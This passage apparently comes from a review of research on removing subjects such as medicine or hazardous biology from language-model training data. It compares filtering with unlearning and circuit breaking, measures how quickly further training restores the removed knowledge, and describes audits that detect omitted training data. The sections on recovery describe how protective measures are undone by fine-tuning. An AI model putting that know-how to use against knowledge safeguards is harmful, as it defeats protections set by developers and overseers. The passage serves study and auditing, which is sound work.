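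When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three kinds of filtered model wrote about low temperatures. One model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. An image classifier trained without automobiles calls them trucks, and these models similarly fell back on the nearest thing in their training data, which for "cold" was the weather. The answers were fluent, so a reader without medical knowledge might not notice that the subject was missing from some of them.

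Rathi and Radford also expressed the loss as wasted computing. Let $L_0(C)$ be the prediction error on medical text of an unfiltered model trained with an amount of computing $C$, and $L_f(C)$ the error of a filtered one. They found the smaller amount $C'$ at which an unfiltered model does equally badly:

$$L_0(C') = L_f(C), \qquad \text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C'}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold when a placeholder replaced the medical tokens. In the second case, an unfiltered model would reach the same error on medical text with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing. The slowdown grew with model size, at least up to 1.8 billion weights. This measure probably overstates the loss of ability, because the filter specifically prevents training from reducing prediction error on medical tokens. The exam results are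 better evidence that the models had failed to learn medicine.

Filtering text also removes its target less completely than deleting a labelled class does. The best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and the labels themselves contained mistakes. A model can still learn from a small amount of leftover text. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from scattered phrases in documents that were otherwise in English. When they deliberately added errors to their filter, even a small increase in errors made it much less effective.

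### How much training restores the subject

A little further training should bring back knowledge that a model has but doesn't use, while a model that never had the knowledge has to learn it from the new text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on about 305 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps. They report that earlier protective methods, which developers apply after training, generally failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted learning the subject at 10,000 steps, although a determined person could train them for longer. They think that finding enough good text on the subject may be a bigger obstacle than computing power.

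Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text a model needed before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared filtered models with an unfiltered model altered by RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on the unwanted subject. Among the largest models, those trained with document filtering needed about 1.5 times as much text as those altered by RMU. Models trained with token filtering needed about 3 times as much when the medical tokens remained in their input and 13 times as much when a placeholder replaced them.

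The models also differed in how their error fell during recovery. The RMU model began with about three times the prediction error of the model trained with placeholders, but its error fell steeply within a few steps, while the filtered models improved gradually. A tester who looked only at the starting error would wrongly conclude that the RMU model contained less information about the missing material, but the first few steps of training would correct that mistake. Recovery separated the two kinds of model more clearly than probes did for single missing classes in image classifiers, where suppressed networks often appeared to contain less information about the class than retrained ones.

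When Rathi and Radford filtered out medical text only after the first 40% of training, instead of from the start, the filter was roughly ten times less effective. An auditor who finds weak knowledge of a subject therefore can't conclude that its text was absent throughout training.

### Can a model infer missing facts?

The results may differ because a model can infer structure from related examples but can't infer isolated facts. It can learn the rules for "a beautiful five days" largely from other English phrases, but it can't work out which drug treats a particular infection from cookery books and legal judgments. O'Brien and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why attempts to filter out toxic language have not given models the lasting resistance seen in their own results. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general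 tendencies that require no such knowledge.

Their experiment with reference material gives this view some support. They wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers and asked each question with and without its summary. The filtered models did well when they had the summary, so they could still read about the subject and use what they read, but they lacked the information itself. However, the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the summary, so the test measures reading more than reasoning about biology.

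However, the comparison between grammar and facts is unfair. Misra and Mahowald's first experiment deleted 0.02% of utterances and kept every related construction, while O'Brien and colleagues deleted more than 8% of documents, along with much of the related science. In the image experiments, networks usually lost more when related classes were removed together, and the same may be true of language. When Misra and Mahowald also removed the related constructions, their models did worse on grammar too.

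Some grammar is arbitrary, so a model can't work out from general rules that "geese" is the plural of "goose". Several of Patil and colleagues' filters remove such words, but only from one position. One filter removes sentences in which "goose" or "geese" is the subject and keeps those in which it is the object. The model can still learn from objects such as "these geese" that the word is plural, and from other nouns how verbs agree with plurals. If the filter had removed "geese" from the whole corpus, the model would presumably have had to guess whether it was plural.

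Conversely, a model can learn part of a fact from related text. When asked about botulism, the model trained with document filtering linked it to contaminated food but named the wrong bacteria. O'Brien and colleagues also trained some models on documents containing invented biology, hoping to make them more ignorant, but the filtered models often did better on the test afterwards. The researchers suspect that exposure to the subject's general style and vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

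The distinction between structure and facts is therefore useful but rough. The result seems to depend on whether the remaining text narrows down the right answer. It usually does for a rule of grammar, which thousands of other sentences also follow, and usually doesn't for the properties of a drug. A fairer test would remove the same amount of text in each case. It could compare deleting only one medical fact with deleting a whole family of related constructions.

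### Ignorance, suppression and refusal

A tester who suspects that a model's training data left out medicine can ask it medical questions, but a failure to answer has several possible causes. The data may have contained no medical text, someone may have suppressed the knowledge after training, or the model may have the knowledge but have been trained by its developer to refuse such questions.

Refusals are easy to spot when the model says it can't help. They matter less if the tester can read the model's probabilities, as in O'Brien and colleagues' second test, and so compare possible answers without asking the model to write one. A refusal also doesn't show that the model has anything to withhold. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones, and the model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered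 model.

It takes more than one test to tell whether a model never learned a subject or learned it and had that knowledge suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering the training data with circuit breaking, a method that alters a trained model so that text on the unwanted subject produces very different activations from before. The table shows how the models did on questions about the subject.

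| Model | Questions alone | Questions with the answer in a supplied text | Questions after further training on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Good | Good | Not the point of the test |
| Trained without the subject | Poor | Good | Still poor |
| Unfiltered, then circuit breaking | Poor | Poor | Suppression quickly wears off |

A model that never learned a subject and a model treated with circuit breaking look alike if the tester only asks questions. Including the answer in the prompt distinguishes them, because the first model can read it there, while circuit breaking interferes with the reading as well. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles also distinguishes them. Those articles don't teach the missing subject, so any knowledge that returns must have been in the model already.

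Both tests have limits. Other forms of suppression might leave reading intact, and a developer can combine filtering with circuit breaking, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The training test requires a copy of the weights. Both tests also require questions on the missing subject, so the tester must already suspect that it is missing.

A low score means little without a comparison. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller unfiltered models were too weak for medical exam scores to show any effect of filtering. The tester needs to know how a normal model of similar size and training would do. Without that baseline, they could compare the suspect model's scores across many subjects and look for one where it does much worse than its general ability would predict. MMLU, a standard test covering 57 topics, might expose a model trained on no medical text but would probably miss a narrower gap.

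A tester who can read token probabilities may not need questions at all. For any document $d$, the tester could compare the suspect model's average prediction error with that of a reference model:

$$e(d) = L_{\text{suspect}}(d) - L_{\text{reference}}(d)$$

Sorting a large, varied collection by $e(d)$ should bring documents on the missing subject to the top. Nobody would have to label the documents or guess the subject beforehand, but the collection would have to include it. The method is a proposal based on Rathi and Radford's results, in which filtering raised the error on medical text far more than on other text. It would work less well on a model altered after training, which can have a very high error on a subject it has learned. It would probably also miss a rare construction, which affects only a few words in any document.

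### Internal signals for unfamiliar names

Language models may also contain a signal that indicates missing knowledge more directly. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for one with sparse autoencoders, the networks described earlier that break activations into entries from a large dictionary. They tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 on the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and ran further tests on Meta's Llama 3.1.

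They first sorted the names by asking the model about them. A name counted as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, such as a film's director and release date, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. For each dictionary entry $j$, they then calculated the share of unknown names that activated it, $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$, and the share of known names, $f_j^{\text{known}}$. The separation score is the difference:

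$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

An entry that responded to 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. To find a signal that held across all four types of name, the researchers chose the entry whose lowest score among the types was highest. They did the same in reverse for known names. The best entries were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the invented film "20 Angry Men", but not to "Michael Jordan" or "12 Angry Men".

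These entries also affected what the model did. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" entry, the smaller Gemma model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also refuse to answer about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" entry could make it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The "unknown" entry reduced attention to the name in later parts of the network, which normally use that attention to retrieve facts about the name.

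The most relevant test for missing training data used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" entries responded to these titles more often and the "known" entries less often. A few titles may still have appeared in the training text, for example because an older song had the same name. Even so, this is evidence that the signal responds to names missing from the training data as well as to names the researchers made up.

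A separate signal for uncertainty was less reliable. Ferrando and colleagues looked for entries that differed between right and wrong answers before the model began to reply. The best one separated them with an AUROC of 0.73, so an auditor using it would get many false alarms.

Ferrando and colleagues ran their main experiments on ordinary models, so they don't show how removing a subject from the training data affects the signal. The closest evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained linear probes on the activations of their filtered models. These probes could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, and the gap shrank as the models grew. But probes on token-filtered models were much worse than probes on the unfiltered model at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease.

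Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models separate tokens they were trained on from tokens they weren't. This would explain both results, since every branch of medicine is equally unfamiliar to them. Probes on image classifiers likewise worked less well with several missing classes than with one. The test on branches of medicine used only the smallest models, with 61 million weights, so larger ones might do better.

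A good result on the first probe would mislead an auditor who took it as a sign of medical knowledge. The second probe is more informative, but it requires labelled text from two branches of the missing subject and a normal model for comparison.

The signal for unknown names might require less, since an auditor would need only names, not questions or answers. The auditor could find the signal with films and songs, then run the model on long lists of drugs, rivers, composers and legal terms to see which list triggered it most often. Obscure names would trigger the signal in any model, so the auditor would still have to compare the results with those of a normal model, or at least choose names that are about equally common in ordinary text.

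O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models, along with circuit-broken versions, partly so that others can study how missing knowledge shows up inside a network. The test would be most useful if it classified names from the hazardous subject as unknown in the filtered models and as known in the circuit-broken ones. That may not happen, because circuit breaking deliberately changes the activations the test uses, and a known name with scrambled activations could look much like an unfamiliar one.

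## Testing whether claimed training data was actually used

Some developers may give an auditor the dataset they say they used for training. The auditor can search it to find out whether medical articles are missing. If the articles are there, it is harder to detect that the developer skipped them during training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call skipping part of the claimed dataset "data subtraction". A developer might do it to save computation, or to avoid training on data that a rule requires it to use.

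Most tests in earlier sections check for missing knowledge, which is hard to detect when related classes supply much of it. Tests of claimed data instead check for memorization of particular examples. Features learned from purses may help a network with backpacks in general, but they shouldn't help it more with the backpack photographs in the claimed dataset than with new ones.

### What the developer hands over

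In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the auditor receives the training data in order, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals during training (checkpoints). A calculation on the dataset determines the random order of the examples. The developer never trains on the last examples in that order, so these held-out examples are a random sample of the claimed data.

The auditor could repeat the training run and compare the results, but that would take as much computing as the original. The statistical tests that Choi and colleagues propose use 1% of the examples and need about 1.3% of the original computing.

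### The memorisation test

Training on a text lowers a model's loss, or prediction error, on that text more than on comparable unseen ones. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint with weights $W_i$, the test defines memorisation as

$$M(d,W_i) = \bar L_{\text{held-out}}(W_i) - L(d,W_i)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\bar L_{\text{held-out}}$ its average over the held-out examples. Memorisation is highest just after the model trains on an example and then fades, so the auditor checks each stretch of training separately:

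1. Take a random sample of the examples that the developer claims to have used between checkpoints $i-1$ and $i$.
2. Calculate how much memorisation of each one rose, $M(d,W_i) - M(d,W_{i-1})$.
3. Do the same for the held-out examples, and note the value that separates the lowest tenth from the rest.
4. Count the share of claimed examples that fall below this value.

If the model trained on all the claimed examples, very few should fall that low. If the developer left some out, those should behave like held-out examples, and about a tenth of them should. Let $F_{\text{claimed}}$, $F_{\text{used}}$ and $F_{\text{held-out}}$ be the shares of each group below the cut-off, and $\kappa$ the fraction left out. Then

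$$F_{\text{claimed}} = (1-\kappa)F_{\text{used}} + \kappa F_{\text{held-out}} \geq \kappa F_{\text{held-out}}$$

and therefore

$$\kappa \leq \lambda = \frac{F_{\text{claimed}}}{F_{\text{held-out}}}$$

Suppose 2% of the claimed examples fall below the cut-off, compared with 10% of the held-out ones. Then $\lambda$ is 0.2, so the developer left out at most 20% of the claimed examples. It may have left out none, because the model could have memorised a few examples poorly. A high $\lambda$ is a reason to investigate, but the auditor has to retrain from one checkpoint to the next to confirm that examples were left out.

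The main experiment used GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text with a checkpoint saved every 1,000 steps. Choi and colleagues simulated leaving out 5%, 50% and 95% of the data, and the test consistently distinguished each case from honest training. They did not try shares smaller than 5%.

The test was weaker on small models. On Pythia, a family of language models with a public training order, $\lambda$ was a poor bound at 70 million weights but a close one at 410 million and 1 billion. In the smallest model, memorisation was also harder to detect near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. Longer gaps between checkpoints raise $\lambda$ even in honest training. With 5,000 steps between checkpoints, $\lambda$ was about 0.05 for the 1-billion-weight model, so even for an honest run, the test could not rule out that up to 5% of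 the data was missing.

All these experiments used language models. Choi and colleagues warn that the test may need changes for image models, which often train on the same data many times. Such a sensitive test is hardly necessary for a classifier with a dropped class, since membership tests on retrained classifiers already identify the deleted photographs as absent from the training data.

### Testing one class at a time

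A dropped class would be very hard to notice in a random sample of all the data. If GPT-2's training examples were 1,024 tokens long, there would be 480,000 of them between checkpoints, and a 1% sample would contain 4,800. A subject that made up a thousandth of the data would contribute about five of those. Leaving it out would raise $\lambda$ by roughly 0.001. The omission that Choi and colleagues detected was far larger, at 5%.

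However, an auditor who has the dataset can sort it by subject and test each subject separately. The whole training run would include about 8,600 examples of the subject considered here. Suppose the auditor samples 200 of them and compares each with held-out examples from the same stretch of training. If the developer left the subject out, about 20 should fall in the lowest tenth. If the model trained on them, perhaps two would. This assumes a rate of 1%, twice the rate implied by a $\lambda$ of 0.05.

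The auditor could run this test on 1,000 subjects without suspecting any one in particular. Flagging a subject when at least 11 of its 200 examples fall in the lowest tenth would catch about 99% of omitted subjects, with about a 1% chance of any false alarm among the 1,000. These figures are calculated assuming independent examples, and nobody appears to have tried the test this way. A dropped class should be easier to find than the same number of examples scattered through the dataset, because with scattered omissions the auditor doesn't know which examples to pool.

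The calculation also assumes that unseen examples of the subject behave like the other held-out examples, which may be false. Loss on repetitive legal forms, for instance, might change very little between checkpoints, whether or not the model trains on them. The forms would then rarely fall in the lowest tenth, and the test would miss their omission. If loss on a subject varies a lot, the test could give a false alarm.

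The remedy is to compare the legal forms claimed as training data with held-out legal forms, but the held-out set may contain too few. A random held-out set of 10,000 examples would contain only about ten from a subject that makes up a thousandth of the data. The developer would have to set aside more examples of each subject before training.

Retraining might not reveal whether so small a class was left out either. Choi and colleagues inferred that it would detect omissions, without testing it on a simulated one. They based this on experiments in which they added undeclared data, the smallest of which added about 3% to one stretch of training. Leaving out a thousandth of the data would change the weights much less, perhaps no more than the ordinary variation between two runs on the same data.

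### Dataset inference

An auditor without checkpoints has to look for memorization in the finished model, where it is much weaker. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, found that tests of whether a single text was in the training data were often no better than guessing. One well-known test, Min-K%, averages the probabilities of a text's least predictable words. Its AUROC was about 0.7 when the training texts were older Wikipedia articles and the unseen ones were newer, but close to 0.5 when both came from the same period.

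They then replaced the older articles with others from the same period that the model hadn't trained on. The AUROC was still about 0.7, so the test had been detecting the age of the articles. A test for a dropped class could go wrong in the same way if the auditor compared medical articles with unseen articles on other subjects.

Dataset inference pools weak signals from many documents. If training on an article shifts its score by a fifth of a standard deviation, the AUROC for single articles is only 0.56, but the averages of 500 seen and 500 unseen articles would differ by more than three standard errors. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) similarly points out that when weak evidence is spread over many documents, each one may fail a test corrected for the number of documents checked, even when the collection as a whole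 has clearly shifted.

For each text, Maini and colleagues calculate 52 scores, many of which overlap. They use half of the suspected training texts and half of the unseen texts to learn which scores help separate the two groups, then combine those scores on the remaining texts and test whether the groups' averages differ. They tried this on Pythia models and 20 parts of the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on. With 1,000 texts from each group, the test detected all 20 parts in the largest model at a threshold of $p<0.1$. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough. Larger models and repeated training data made detection easier.

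There were no false alarms when they compared two groups of unseen texts. The threshold is stricter than it sounds, because they combined ten overlapping runs with the formula

$$p_{\text{combined}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{10}(1-p_i)$$

If all ten runs gave the same $p_i$, it would have to be below about 0.01 for the combined value to fall below 0.1. Still, 20 comparisons without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

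Many parts of the Pile are ordinary categories, such as court opinions, patents and mathematics problems, so these are among the published results closest to a test for a whole category. *Property existence* tests are a similar method for image generators. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the training set included any images of a particular brand of car. It also warns that training texts recovered from a language model are usually a biased sample, so failing to recover any medical text would be weak evidence that medicine was missing.

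### Finding comparable unseen texts

Even texts by the same author on similar topics may not be comparable. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, randomly divided one blogger's posts into groups and fine-tuned a Pythia model on one of them. They then compared two groups left out of fine-tuning. Dataset inference wrongly identified one of these groups as training data in all five versions of the test, with $p$-values of 0.002 or less. Each post had its own topic and vocabulary, and those small differences were enough to cause the false positives.

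More examples may also be impossible to get. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) notes that a dataset's source may no longer be available. The requirement is stricter for a dropped class, because the unseen examples have to come from that class.

Zhao and colleagues generate the comparison texts. They cut the suspected texts into short passages, fine-tune another language model on some of them, and use it to write new endings for the rest. They then train two classifiers to distinguish real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the suspect model's scores. If the second classifier does better, the scores must differ between real and generated endings in a way that the wording doesn't explain, which suggests that the suspect model was trained on the real ones.

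The test used 16 parts of the Pile and a Pythia model with 1 billion weights. At a $p$-value threshold of 0.05, the method correctly identified all 16 sets of training texts and all 16 sets of unseen ones. Some results were close to the threshold, with $p$-values of 0.04 for Wikipedia articles in the training data and 0.06 for unseen texts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The method suits a dropped class because the comparison texts come from the class itself, but the class must be large enough to supply them. The experiment used 1,000 real and 1,000 artificial endings to train the classifiers, and as many again for the final test.

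### When the test finds no sign of use

Dataset inference starts from the assumption that the model didn't train on the data and tests for evidence that it did. An auditor looking for an omission is interested in the case where the test finds no such evidence, but, as with the visualisations, that result means little if the test often misses data the model did train on.

Zhao and colleagues' 16 successes in 16 attempts are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 17%. At that miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a negative result would be only about six times as likely for an omitted class as for a used one. An auditor could estimate the miss rate by running the test on similar classes that the model is known to have trained on.

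Niu and colleagues offer stronger guarantees, but against the opposite mistake of identifying unused documents as used. Their method compares each document's score with those of documents known to be unseen, then lists the documents that the model probably trained on. If the two groups are comparable, the method limits the expected share of wrongly listed documents. A rights holder needs that protection before accusing a developer of using a book. But the guarantee doesn't limit how many used documents are missing from the list, so an auditor can't assume that unlisted documents were omitted from training.

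### Using the order of training

A test based on training order needs no comparison texts. Models retain recent examples better than earlier ones, so a model trained on the medical articles in the claimed order should tend to give later articles a higher probability than earlier ones. If the order was random and the model never trained on the articles, their positions should be unrelated to their probabilities.

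Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this effect to test whether one model derives from another. They calculate the rank correlation between an example's place in the training order and the probability that the suspect model assigns to it. They can also use an independent model to correct for some texts being easier to predict than others. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another public model family, and the correlation with the original training order had a $p$-value of about $10^{-8}$ or less in all but six.

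They applied this to whole training runs, and nobody appears to have used it to look for an omitted class. A class has far fewer examples than a whole run. With the 8,600 examples in the earlier calculation, the true correlation would have to be at least about 0.035 for a test at the 5% level to detect it 95% of the time. Kuditipudi and colleagues describe the probabilities of individual examples as noisy, so a small class might show no clear trend even if the model had trained on it.

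### Recording the data during training

A developer who expects an audit can record what happens as the model trains. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that adds an entry to a signed record at every update. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the examples and short summaries of the weights before and after the update. The software also repeats a random sample of updates to check that the recorded examples produce the recorded change. On a model with 2 billion weights, the software added at most 19% to training time.

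When it checked 1% of updates, the system detected removed sequences almost every time, at least when enough were removed to matter for data poisoning (tampering with training data to change a model's behaviour). An omission that affects $n$ updates goes undetected by the random checks with probability $0.99^n$, assuming that repeating an update always reveals a missing example. An omission affecting 10 updates would be caught about 10% of the time, and one affecting 300 about 95% of the time. In the GPT-2 run described above, a subject making up a thousandth of the data should appear in about 6,900 of the 18,000 updates, so the checks would almost certainly detect its omission.

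With the record, the auditor also doesn't need to find comparable examples, because they can look up the fingerprints of the medical articles directly. But the developer has to start the record before training, so this method can't be used on models already trained without one.
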